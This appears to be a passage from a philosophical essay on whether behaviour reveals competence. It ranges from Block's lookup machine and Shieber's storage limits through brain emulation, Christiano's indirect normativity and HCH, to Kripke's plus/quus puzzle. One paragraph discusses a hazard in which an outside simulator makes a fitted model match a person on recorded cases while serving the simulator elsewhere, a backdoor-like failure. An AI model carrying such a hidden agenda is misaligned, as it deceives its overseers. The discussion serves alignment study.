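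One objection is that the machine's list runs out after an hour. Block replies that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. But a follower of Chomsky would say that people stop only because of death, boredom and limited memory, and that if we idealise those away, a person could go on indefinitely while the list would still end. Block concedes this, but adds that describing such an idealisation requires separating a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motives, which means making claims about what is inside her. Anyone who thinks that behaviour alone is enough therefore cannot use this idealisation as an objection to Block's machine.

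Another objection is that the list would be too large to build. Block starts from a figure of about $10^{30}$ grammatical twenty-word sentences, assumes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Even an imaginary counterexample would refute the claim that intelligence is simply the ability to converse.

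### How long the list would last

Someone who wants to know whether an actual system is intelligent can ignore machines that are physically impossible. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and asks how long a conversation it could sustain in our universe.

English text carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. Each extra word multiplies the number of things the judge might plausibly have said by about $2^5$, or 32. Suppose a test lasts five minutes and the judge does half the talking. At 200 words a minute, she says 500 words, or 2,500 bits. She could have said any of about $2^{2500}$ things, which is more than $10^{752}$, and the tree needs a reply ready for each. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than $10^{200}$ bits, generously assuming that every cube of space $10^{-35}$ metres across could store a bit. Even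 if each reply took up a single bit, the machine would need more than $10^{552}$ universes.

A tree that fills the universe can handle about 670 bits of input from the judge, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Leaving gaps in the tree hardly extends this limit. If the tree covers half of the possible conversations, they can be one bit longer, which is a fifth of a word. If it covers one in a million, they can be four words longer, but the machine will fail nearly every test.

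A very large store would also be slow, because no signal can reach the right entry and return faster than light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes this delay into account and concludes that Block's machine is no objection to the Turing test. By Shieber's later calculations, a store the size of the universe could cover 36.6 seconds of conversation if signals took no time to travel. With travel time included, the largest store that could answer in time has a radius of about 13 light-seconds and covers 26.9 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre covers 5.6 seconds. These results barely depend on the physical assumptions, because the length of the conversation grows only with the logarithm of the storage. If the universe could hold $10^{1000}$ times as much as he first assumed, the limit would still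 be about 800 words.

So a system that copes with several minutes of unpredictable conversation must be working out its replies with something vastly smaller than a list of all the possible ones. Subtraction is a smaller example. There are about $10^{40}$ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far more than the atoms in a human body. A pupil who correctly subtracts a random selection of these pairs has not memorised the answers, so she must have a compact method that also works for the pairs she wasn't given.

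Block had anticipated this kind of reply. If we define intelligence as the ability to converse without using exponentially large storage, we add a condition about the machine's insides, which is what he wanted. Shieber accepts the condition but argues that we can check it from outside, because no machine has enough storage to pass a test of more than a minute without meeting it. This seems right as a point about evidence, because Block's example assumes unlimited storage.

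But compression is evidence of some rule, and that rule may be wrong. The pupil's faulty procedure, for example, is also compact. Someone still has to mark her answers, just as someone has to decide which of a machine's replies are sensible.

Shieber's limit also doesn't rule out a fraudulent program small enough to fit on a real computer. Block suggests combining a modest list with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and imitating an ordinary person in a long test, who would get bored, misread questions, ramble and complain. Whether the test exposes such a program depends heavily on what the judge asks. Shieber claims only to have defeated the argument from memorising, and says that some other argument against the test might succeed.

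### Testing a system on something unfamiliar

In *General intelligence test*, Stuart Armstrong defines general intelligence as not behaving stupidly in a new environment. He would not accept the Turing test as definitive evidence about a system whose makers had optimised it for the test. The number of possible conversations is vast, but perhaps many are so alike that a program could get by with some simple ways of classifying them and the internet's store of examples. He therefore proposes testing a system on a real problem outside the area it was prepared for, without announcing the test in advance and with the freedom to change the rules. The essential condition is that the tester could have picked anything.

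This fixes the weakest point of the sampling argument, because the tester now deliberately samples from outside the range the makers expected. It also makes the test much harder to pass. In the comments on the essay, one reader objects that people fail at ordinary tasks such as finding a typo in a web page's code, and another asks what "stupidly" means. Armstrong says that humans are stupid in many domains, that groups with computers and plenty of time do better than individuals, and that generality is a matter of degree. A failure on his test is therefore hard to interpret, because the cause may only be that a person hasn't had a week's practice at fixing web pages, or that a system has no arm to catch a ball with.

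Another commenter distinguishes knowledge, which is how many environments an agent has already adapted to, from adaptability, which is how quickly it finds good actions in a new one. Block's list has a huge amount of knowledge but no adaptability. A conversation can test both, but a judge who sticks to familiar subjects will mostly test knowledge.

### From predicting people to surpassing them

A record of human behaviour can also be used to build a new system. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text, most of it written by people. That makes it a behavioural model of writers in general. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such a model could surpass the people it learns from. He said that to predict text really well, a network has to work out what produced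 it, including the thoughts and circumstances of its writers. If the network is good enough at this, we can ask it what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but the network could extrapolate from the people who do.

A network could be trained on thousands of pupils' subtraction exercise books, each with a mark on the cover. Pupils with higher marks borrow more reliably and make fewer slips. If we then asked the network for a book with a higher mark than any in its data, it might well produce one with no errors, although no pupil ever did. It can extrapolate because the teacher's marks rank the books from worse to better. Ordinary text contains similar signals, in corrections, reviews and prizes, but they reflect what people thought was good. If we asked a network trained on ordinary text to write as someone wiser than anybody in its data,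 it may continue the trend, or it may write what ordinary people expect a sage to sound like.

Accurate prediction can even require a worse answer. Nearly every amateur paper that claims to prove a famous conjecture contains a mistake, so a good predictor that has read the title page should expect a flawed proof. Similarly, if a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, a perfect predictor of that pupil would answer 205 − 68 with 263 instead of 137.

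*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can take much more ability than writing it. Anyone can write "2021 = 43 × 47" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a reader who has seen only "2021 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but no known method makes it feasible to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Similarly, researchers can copy the results in a scientific paper from an instrument, whereas someone predicting those results would have to know enough about nature to guess them. So a system as clever as the cleverest writer on the internet could still get better at prediction by becoming cleverer.

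Yudkowsky is right that the task has no ceiling at the human level, but a system trained on a hard task may not learn to do it well. He says that such a system will not factor very large numbers. Sutskever also limited his claim to what a good enough network could do. Someone still has to show that training produces the ability with realistic amounts of data and computing, although Iris van Rooij and colleagues have argued from a theorem that learning human-like behaviour from samples is intractable in general. Someone also has to show that the system will use the ability to give true answers when the most likely human answer is false. Some models have outperformed the people whose records they learned from, for example in chess. The evidence from the most capable language models is harder to interpret because their makers also reward them for correct answers, which may explain an improvement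 that prediction alone would not have produced.

### Copying the signs of a mind

A system that learns to write as people do also learns to produce the signs by which people recognise each other's minds. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that this makes those signs weaker evidence of a mind. Birds, for example, learn to avoid monarch butterflies, whose orange and black wings go with a foul taste. If another species evolved the same pattern because it looks like a monarch's, the pattern is no longer a reliable sign of the taste, since the species would have it either way. A mimic may still taste foul. The viceroy was the textbook example of a tasty mimic until biologists fed birds viceroys without their wings and found that the birds disliked them too.

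Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to consciousness, meaning having experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red. If we met aliens who talked, traded and built cities, they think we should presume that the aliens were conscious, because otherwise humans would have to have been extraordinarily lucky. The aliens' behaviour developed independently of ours. A robot designed to look and sound conscious to humans gives us no such reason to presume that it is conscious, because the design would explain its behaviour whether or not it felt anything.

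The argument is much weaker when the question is about intelligence, as a comparison from Shieber helps to show. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school because coughing is only a sign of the infection, but he cannot fake fluent Italian through an hour's conversation with an Italian, because speaking like that is being fluent. Similarly, a program that gets new twenty-digit subtractions right can subtract, even if its makers only wanted it to look like a good pupil. Mimicry is a problem for judging intelligence when the signs are easier to produce than the ability, as with a confident tone or the layout of a mathematical proof, where the remedy is to check the proof itself.

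A defender of behavioural evidence could also object that children learn to talk by copying adults, yet nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that they have minds. But we have other reasons to think a child is conscious, such as her human brain and her crying before she could copy anyone, so we don't have to rely on her speech alone.

Copying is also a poor explanation when a system succeeds at something quite unlike anything it has copied. Armstrong's test checks for that kind of success, which can be good evidence of intelligence. An equivalent test for consciousness is harder to devise, because human writing is full of descriptions of what it is like to be in pain or in love, and a system that has learned from it can repeat them. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed testing whether a system develops ideas about consciousness on its own, but the test only works if its makers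 have kept it from learning what people say about the subject, which rules out models trained on ordinary human text.

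## The view that idealisation should start from a copied brain

A system that learns from human text may pick up the outward signs of a mind without whatever normally produces them. A copied brain is less open to this doubt because it reproduces the causes of the behaviour. Some people therefore want to copy a particular person, errors included, and see what she comes up with when she has more time, better tools or the help of other copies.

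This view is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which of the subtraction pupil's answers are errors. If she would work out for herself, given a month and a purse of coins, that 263 is wrong, then the correction comes from her. But someone still has to choose how long she gets and what she works with, and most of the argument about this view concerns choices of that kind.

### What counts as a copy

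Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report that grew out of an Oxford workshop, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which reproduces what a system does but not the inner workings that bring it about. Suppose a brain in state $x(t)$ receives an input $I$, moves to a new state and produces an output $O(t)$:

$$x(t+1)=f(I,x(t)),\qquad O(t)=g(x(t))$$

A computer model with its own rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the brain if, when started in a matching state, it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if $F$ is the same as the brain's rule $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. Block's machine, which stores Aunt Bertha's replies in a tree, would at best simulate her, because nothing in it corresponds to her remembering something or changing her mind.

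No copy is likely to meet this definition exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the original and the copy do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated pupil might then slip on different digits from the original girl, as the girl herself might have if she had sat down a minute later, but both should still answer 263 to 205 − 68.

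Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in emulating a brain. The lowest three are an inventory of the brain's components, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. These are useful but are not yet emulations. A functional emulation produces some of the activity typical of a brain, such as a sleeping or waking state. A species-generic emulation has the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever humans can learn, but it does not reproduce a particular person. An individual emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom also list three higher levels that they do not examine: a copy that could fill the person's social role, perhaps well enough to fool people who know her; a copy with conscious experiences like hers; and a copy that is the same person continuing.

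If a generic emulation learned to borrow in a week, that would be evidence of what human beings can learn, but very weak evidence of what this girl can do now. An emulation of her own brain might also differ from her, because the activity of an individual emulation only has to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. A copy could arguably meet that standard and still subtract correctly. An experimenter studying the girl's subtraction would have to check the copy against her exercise book, so her behaviour remains part of the evidence even after her brain is scanned.

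Sandberg and Bostrom think a brain could be copied without understanding how it produces intelligence, given a complete record of its parts and the rules by which they affect one another. This works only if details below some level can be ignored, just as one can predict what a computer will do from its logic without following every electric current. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop put that level between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside the neurons.

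In MIRI's 2014 interview *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, objects that the white paper behind the report deals almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure. It does not explain how to work out what an unknown component does, which engineers call system identification. Solving this problem would presumably involve fitting models to inputs and outputs again, but for one small part of a brain at a time.

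### A scan or a life's records

In a 2010 essay on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts copying a person by scanning her brain with reconstructing her from records, such as videos, letters, medical data and the memories of people who knew her. He thinks something far more intelligent than us might be able to build a close functional copy from these records.

Reconstruction is much like the behavioural approach, except that whoever rebuilds the person can ignore any program that could have written her letters but doesn't work like a human brain. They will still have to fill gaps with what is typical of other people. Suppose all the pupil's surviving sums are like 87 − 34, which her faulty procedure gets right. Someone rebuilding her would probably give her correct subtraction, because most adults have it. A good enough scan would copy whichever procedure she had, even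 if nobody could find it in the scan.

### One person with unlimited time

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this kind of idealisation to human values. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a standard by describing a process that would find it. Christiano wanted a precise goal for an AI system and defined it by what one person would conclude under very favourable conditions.

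The construction begins with a record of what reaches that person's senses and what she does in response. The model of her is the simplest program that fits this data. This picks out a definite mathematical object even if nobody can scan a brain or find the program. The construction then describes a hypothetical setting in which the modelled person has a vastly powerful computer and as much time as she needs. Whatever she finally writes down counts as her idealised judgement, and the AI system's goal is to do well by that judgement.

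Nobody would have to run the process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay that criticises the proposal, compares the result to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but hard to calculate exactly. Mathematicians can estimate that number without counting, and an AI system might similarly estimate what the person would conclude. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

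Christiano had already recognised a problem with the word "simplest" four months earlier. *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) considers definitions of a person that measure simplicity by the length of a program. A program that listed every connection in a human brain would be enormous, since there are about $10^{14}$ of them. A program for the whole universe might be much shorter, provided that the universe began simply, follows simple laws and involves no randomness. It would also have to locate the person, but fewer than 700 bits can pick out one of Shieber's $10^{200}$ tiny cubes of space, and a few hundred more can pick out a moment. So the shortest program might compute the history of the universe and read off what she types. It would fit the data perfectly, but we could not move her into the hypothetical setting, because the program has no separate model of her.

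Another hazard arises if someone with far greater resources is simulating the person and her surroundings. The simulator could work out what experiment we were doing and manipulate the results without her noticing. A model fitted to those results might behave like her in every recorded case but do what the simulator wanted in the hypothetical setting. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops a related argument that its author credits to Christiano. The Solomonoff prior gives every program a weight that shrinks with its length, and some short programs may describe worlds whose inhabitants would try to influence anyone who relied on the prior for predictions.

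This sounds far-fetched, and it matters mainly to someone who actually searches through all possible programs. A brain scan avoids much of the problem because it separates the person from the rest of the universe before the modelling begins. Christiano's definition could include a similar restriction, but someone would have to say precisely what counts as a model of a person. He considers changes to the measure of simplicity that might prevent particular hazards, but he finds no general solution.

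Even with a perfect model of a person's brain, someone would have to choose the conditions in which the emulated person thinks. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people tend to be less generous and to think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But part of our sympathy for others comes from knowing what hunger is like, so perhaps the person should get hungry but make no decisions until she has eaten. Someone also has to decide whose brain to use and how long to leave her thinking. Each of these seemingly technical choices is a normative assumption about what makes a judgement better.

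In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of an outcome as how good he would judge it "after an idealized process of reflection". He argues that reflection used to guide an AI system's actions need only be as wise as the system, because his reasons for approving of an action make no difference if the system could never anticipate them. That much wisdom may be enough for choosing actions, but it gives no reason to think the reflection has brought out everything the person is capable of.

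How much these choices matter depends on the question. For 205 − 68, they hardly matter, because almost any sensible room with enough time and some coins should lead to 137. But if a person's conclusions about justice depended on whether she reflected for ten years or a thousand, we would need a reason to prefer one duration, and we could not get that reason from the emulation without relying on a judgement of hers that we had already decided to trust.

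### People who consult copies of themselves

Christiano later replaced the very long reflection with many short ones. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines having a few days to answer a question $Q$. He can write programs, do experiments and talk to friends, and he also has a function $J$ that immediately answers any other question he puts to it. Call his eventual answer $R[Q,J]$. If $J$ always gives the answer that he would have given with its help, then

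$$J(Q)=R[Q,J]\quad\text{for every question }Q,$$

and Christiano says that $J$ reflects his considered judgement. A result in mathematics, Brouwer's fixed point theorem, guarantees that at least one such function exists if its answers may be partly random. In 2016 he described much the same idea as a person consulting a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer with the machine's help. He called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

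Chess shows how this could work. Someone who wants to know whether White can win from a certain position asks about every position that White's next move could produce. If White wins from any of them, the answer is yes. A copy of the person answers each question in the same way, and so on down to checkmates that anyone who knows the rules can recognise. If the copies handle draws properly, the answer will be right even though each copy looks only one move ahead. Copies can do a long calculation similarly, each doing one step and asking for the result of the rest. Turing's clerk worked in much the same way, doing one step at a sitting and leaving a note.

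Copies of herself would help the subtraction pupil with some of her errors. If each copy handled one column, nobody would lose her place in a twenty-digit sum. She could also give each column to three copies and take the majority answer. If each copy slipped independently on one digit in fifty, two or more would slip on the same column only about once in 850. But all the copies would answer 263 to 205 − 68, because they would share her faulty procedure. They would find the error only if one of them thought to check whether 263 + 68 makes 205, and trusted the result over her rule.

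The scheme also assumes that people can divide hard problems into pieces that a copy can finish in a few days, knowing only what is in the question. Christiano admits that most questions, such as the best way to get to the moon, do not divide as neatly as chess, but he thinks the ability to consider every intermediate question would still be powerful. It is less clear how the scheme would handle understanding that grows over years. A historian may come to sense that a document is a forgery before she can say why, but a fresh copy of her younger self would need that sense to be written down.

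In an experiment reported in 2020, the non-profit research organisation Ought tested divided reasoning with human participants. Researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews, and each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The combined judgements exposed some bad arguments, because participants found steps in them implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. The experiment tested only strangers with little training, working under one set of instructions. Copies of one careful person might disagree less, but they would share that person's blind spots.

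Several functions may also satisfy Christiano's equation. If the person always passed on whatever $J$ told her, the equation would hold for any $J$, including one that answered 263. Christiano imagines a virus-like answer that leads whoever reads it to give the same answer to every question. He thinks this extreme case unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly, but he takes seriously the risk that misleading answers could spread. He suggests examining the reasoning in enormous detail or requiring every chain of questions to end. Copying the person's brain does not settle which of these rules to use, so whoever sets up the scheme has to choose.

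HCH could use a program that predicts what the person would say instead of copies of her brain. In Christiano's version, the program answers 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% the person answers and the program learns from her. He points out that training the program on random questions would be useless, because almost every possible string of characters is meaningless. A program could get 99.999% of random questions right and still fail on every sensible one. He would instead train it on the kind of questions the person actually asks. Replacing the copies with a predictor makes HCH a version of the behavioural approach, and the scheme can then be no better than the predictor.

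### Finding the algorithm in the brain

In the MetaEthical.AI project, June Ku proposes that the experimenter interpret the brain before idealising it. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it. For a given brain, Ku looks for the decision algorithm (a set of beliefs and values, and a procedure for choosing what to do) that best describes the person.

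The algorithm has to mirror the brain's causal structure, so that its steps correspond to processes that occur there. It should also compress the person's behaviour, so the algorithm plus a list of exceptions should give a short description of what she does. These requirements work well on the pupil. Attributing correct subtraction to her would require an exception for nearly every column in which the lower digit is larger. Her faulty procedure needs exceptions only for slips, and it presumably corresponds to something in her brain.

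Compression and causal structure together rule out many interpretations that behaviour alone would allow. This matters because there are formal arguments that we cannot use a person's behaviour alone to distinguish what she wants from how poorly she pursues it. But Ku also asks for charity, which means preferring an interpretation that makes the person more rational, other things being equal. Charity is a normative assumption, since an interpreter cannot apply it without a view of what rationality is. Someone also has to decide how much longer an interpretation can be if it makes the person more rational.

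Ku idealises the result using the person's own higher-level norms, including those the person would use to revise her other values and ways of deciding. If the pupil accepts that her sums should agree with what she can count out in coins, this norm conflicts with her procedure, and working out the norm's consequences leads to 137. This explains the source of the correction better than Christiano's account, which leaves it to whatever happens in the room. Ku's account also assumes that people have norms stable enough to guide such corrections.

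A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, which presents Ku's design, doubts that assumption. The commenter thinks a person's fundamental norms determine little of her moral opinions, and that much of the rest depends on her surroundings, especially how people around her compete for status. The commenter prefers Christiano's 2012 construction because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. That seems right, but it assumes less partly because it leaves the person to decide, and she may decide differently in different surroundings.

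### Whether long reflection would damage her

Someone who spends centuries alone with a computer might become obsessive, forget why she began or talk herself into something absurd. Human minds are not very robust even over a few hours. A strong magnetic pulse to the right part of the brain can briefly stop a person speaking, and a small dose of LSD can change her beliefs about the world. If the emulation's thinking deteriorates in the second century, its final answer may be no better than the ordinary person's and may not be recognisably hers.

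Defenders can propose giving the emulated person company, or starting a fresh copy every few days, as HCH does. In Christiano's essay, the same few days unfold again and again with different questions, so nobody has to endure a century alone. Fresh copies could also check the conclusions of a copy that had been thinking for longer, but they might not be able to tell whether she had gone mad or understood something they had not. Similarly, the pupil who writes 263 may see a teacher's insistence on turning one of the hundreds into ten tens as an arbitrary trick, and she would be wrong to reject it for that reason.

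Critics also argue from these dangers that if we can already describe ways in which the process would produce bad judgements, then "a good judgement" cannot mean "whatever the process produces". I think this succeeds against using an emulation to define good judgement, but a process that sometimes goes wrong can still provide evidence about which judgements are good, as a calculator that sometimes goes wrong can still provide evidence about a sum.

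### Whether one person is enough

Some people may not get far however long they think. Christiano raises this objection himself, using the example of a four-year-old whose considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. Consulting any number of copies of herself would not help, because none of them would know what to ask.

Christiano replies that adults may have crossed a threshold. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?", and a few days are long enough to use the answer. The threshold seems real in chess, since a child with copies would still play terribly, while an adult with copies would probably play perfectly. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the same holds more widely. If it doesn't, he accepts that the child's failure strongly suggests we would fail too, although our considered judgement might still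 be much wiser than we are.

Unlimited computing would help a person who is poor at inventing things but good at judging them. She could be shown every possible proof or design in turn and keep the better of each pair. However, a search through every possible argument will find some that are very persuasive and wrong, and her judgement has to be good enough to reject them. Reflection also cannot supply missing facts. Christiano notes that nobody could work out Mars's exact weight without the relevant observations, so a failure of this kind would not count against her intelligence.

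### Harm to the copy

If an emulated pupil is conscious, setting her the same sum a thousand times may amount to making a thousand children do it. Some of the most informative experiments would also be the most unpleasant for her, such as keeping her awake to see which errors come from tiredness. Sandberg and Bostrom left ethics out of their 2008 report, but Sandberg returned to it in a 2014 paper. He proposed that experimenters assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. On that principle, a badly made copy also deserves care, because it might suffer in ways its makers did not intend.

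An experimenter could ask the original person for permission before the scan, but the copy would have interests of her own and might withdraw that consent. A child could not give consent at all. Sandberg also discusses protecting emulations from pain, which may be easier in software than in a living body. That would suit many experiments, but pain and worry affect how people think, so removing them could change the performance that the experimenter wants to explain.

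Christiano's definitions avoid the problem if nobody runs them, since estimating what a person would say need not involve creating her. But a program that predicted her reasoning in enough detail could end up reproducing it, so the estimate might become harder to distinguish from an emulation as it improved. Restoring the pupil to her starting state after each run gives the experimenter a clean comparison, but it erases everything she has thought since. If she is conscious, she may have reason to object to that even when the sum itself was harmless.

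## The view that finite behaviour fixes no particular competence

However often an experimenter runs an emulated pupil, the result is a finite list of answers. Sceptics argue that many different abilities would produce the same list, so the list cannot establish which one the pupil has. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued for this by asking what a person means by a plus sign. The mathematician Edward Moore had already proved a similar result about machines that an observer can test but not open.

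### Plus and quus

Kripke published his argument in 1982 in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. He called it "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*), but treating it as his own is simplest.

Suppose the pupil, who adds better than she subtracts, has only ever added numbers below 57. Her teacher asks for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5, because by "+" she has always meant a different function called quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes it like this:

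$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she has added numbers above the threshold, the sceptic can choose a higher one, since there will always be larger numbers she has not added.

Kripke admits that the sceptic's suggestion is "absolutely wild". But it is not contradictory, so if it is false, some fact about the pupil must make it false. The sceptic even lets her remember everything she has done and inspect everything in her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), this is why most philosophers think Kripke is asking whether there is any fact about what she meant. Ordinary scepticism about knowledge is only about whether we could find it out.

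The pupil might reply that she learned a rule, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts them all. But perhaps by "count" she has always meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if either of the two heaps had 57 or more marbles. If she explains what she means by "count", the sceptic can reinterpret those words too. A mental picture of two heaps doesn't help either, because it would fit quus as well as addition.

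### What she would have said

The most widely discussed reply appeals to the pupil's dispositions, meaning what she would do in various circumstances. Nobody asked her for 68 + 57 last year, but she would have said 125 if they had, so she meant plus. This deals with a threshold of 57, but Kripke raises three further problems.

One is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and then everything she would ever say fits both functions.

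She is also disposed to make mistakes, and if we infer competence directly from dispositions, we can never count a systematic mistake as an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who never carries and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function his answers follow, then 28 is the right answer to the question as he understands it. Likewise, 263 would be the right answer to 205 − 68 for our pupil.

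The last problem is that a disposition concerns what she will say, while meaning plus settles what she should say if she wants to stick to what she meant. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning something creates obligations. But the problem arises even from the weaker claim, which most accept, that if she means plus, 125 is correct and 5 is incorrect, whichever she says.

### Giving her a bigger brain

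A natural answer to the problem of finite dispositions is to idealise, and say that the pupil would give the sum of two enormous numbers if she lived long enough and had enough memory. The philosopher Simon Blackburn compares her to a glass, which is fragile even near the star Alpha Centauri. The glass would decay before we could get it there, but we know it would break if struck there.

Paul Boghossian points out that the glass near Alpha Centauri is the same glass, with the same physical structure, whereas the pupil might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. We learn little about her as she is now from what she would do with such a brain. She might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with it, but nobody would conclude that she has the potential to be world champion.

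Kripke objects that we have no idea what someone with a hugely enlarged brain would say. She might go mad. We can insist that she would carry out her original intention, but then she would give the sum if she had meant plus and say 5 if she had meant quus. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, quotes Kripke's conclusion that the claim about what she would say is true only because of what she meant, which is the fact that the sceptic denies.

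Engineers could try this with an emulation. Speeding it up would not help, because the emulated pupil would still die of old age at the same point in the sum. She needs more life or more memory, and an engineer has to choose how to provide it. If the engineer adds a billion simulated neurons, some ways of connecting them to the rest would let her keep track of enormous numbers and add them. Others would give her seizures, and others would make her answer 5 whenever a number was too long for her old brain. If the engineer chooses the first kind because they keep her adding, her correct answers are no evidence that she was an adder before.

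We would test her ability much better by giving her pencil and paper and letting a fresh copy of her take over for each column, because we already have evidence about every copy.

### Short steps and long sums

Jared Warren defended a similar idea about dispositions in 2020. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, explains it with column addition. Warren starts from small sums that a person can answer directly. The person cannot answer 1,091 + 2,906 at a glance, but she is disposed to add column by column and arrive at 3,997. If the two numbers were long enough, she would die before finishing. Even so, for each column, she is disposed to write the correct digit if someone shows her the two digits and any carried 1. Warren says these linked dispositions amount to a composite disposition to give the sum.

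Adding a column involves only 200 possible cases, since there are ten possible upper digits, ten possible lower digits and either a carried 1 or none. A child could work through all of them in an afternoon. The possible cases are the same for the third column and the trillionth, so she needs no extra brain matter to add later columns.

This is a good answer to the problem of finite dispositions, and Guardo, who rejects Warren's theory for another reason, calls it promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Blackburn's version that we cannot say someone is using a procedure without assuming that she follows a rule. Warren can avoid this objection by speaking only of what she would write in each column. But the sceptic can then say that her trillionth digit, although she would certainly write it, is a mistake by the rule she means. Composition shows that she has dispositions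 about long sums, but not that they are correct, and it extends her faulty subtraction just as easily.

### Correcting oneself

If the pupil forgets to carry and writes 115 for 68 + 57, she will probably correct it when she checks. Warren uses this tendency to correct mistakes to separate errors from meaning. He counts an answer only if she would give it in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, where nothing interferes with her thinking, and if the share of wrong answers approaches zero as she keeps trying. An answer she gives once when exhausted fails these conditions.

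They deal well with slips but not with systematic errors. Smith, rested and sober, will answer 28 however often he checks, so we have to look further to show that he means addition. Perhaps if he counted two groups of nineteen marbles, he would get 38 and abandon his written method. But someone else might trust the method and decide that he had miscounted the marbles. We can call one reaction a correction and the other a lapse only if we already assume something about what the person was trying to do.

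Guardo raises a more general objection by asking why a person's sober dispositions, rather than her drunk ones, should determine what she means. Choosing the sober ones because they give the right answers would be circular. To pick out normal conditions, Warren relies partly on the conditions in which human thinking evolved. Oxygen, for example, affects how people think but does not interfere with it, because people evolved breathing it. This may identify normal conditions without mentioning addition, but we would still need a reason why those conditions, and not others, decide which answers are correct.

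Berg also constructs a rival that passes Warren's test of repeated checking. Suppose the pupil does the same sum repeatedly and always gives the correct answer. The sceptic claims that she means a function that requires her to quadd on prime-numbered attempts (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and to add on the rest. By that standard, she is wrong on every prime-numbered attempt. But primes become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 among the first hundred numbers, and fewer than 8 per hundred, on average, among the first million. The share of her answers that the sceptic counts as errors therefore shrinks towards zero, as Warren requires.

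Warren could reply that real errors have causes such as tiredness, whereas nothing happens to the pupil on the seventh attempt that doesn't also happen on the eighth. This reply is sensible, but it relies on a preference for functions that treat similar cases alike, which doesn't come from repeated checking.

### Simpler rules and ordinary idealisations

David Lewis defended such a preference in 1983. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that people's words and intentions refer to the most natural candidates that fit their behaviour. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, but Lewis wrote that quaddition "is worse by a disjunction", meaning that its definition needs an "or" to cover two different cases.

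Kripke rejects an appeal to simplicity, because simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about. On Lewis's view, naturalness helps to make it a fact that she means plus. If he is right, naturalness can rule out quus, its versions with higher thresholds and Berg's function. But Boghossian doubts that the idea of naturalness that suits physical properties, such as electric charge, also applies to mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people know what they mean without comparing the naturalness of hypotheses. That objection is weaker, because facts that we never consult can still help to determine what we mean.

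Even if Lewis is right, naturalness gives no reason to credit the pupil with the correct rule when she writes 263 instead of 137, because the faulty rule is simpler and fits her exercise book better.

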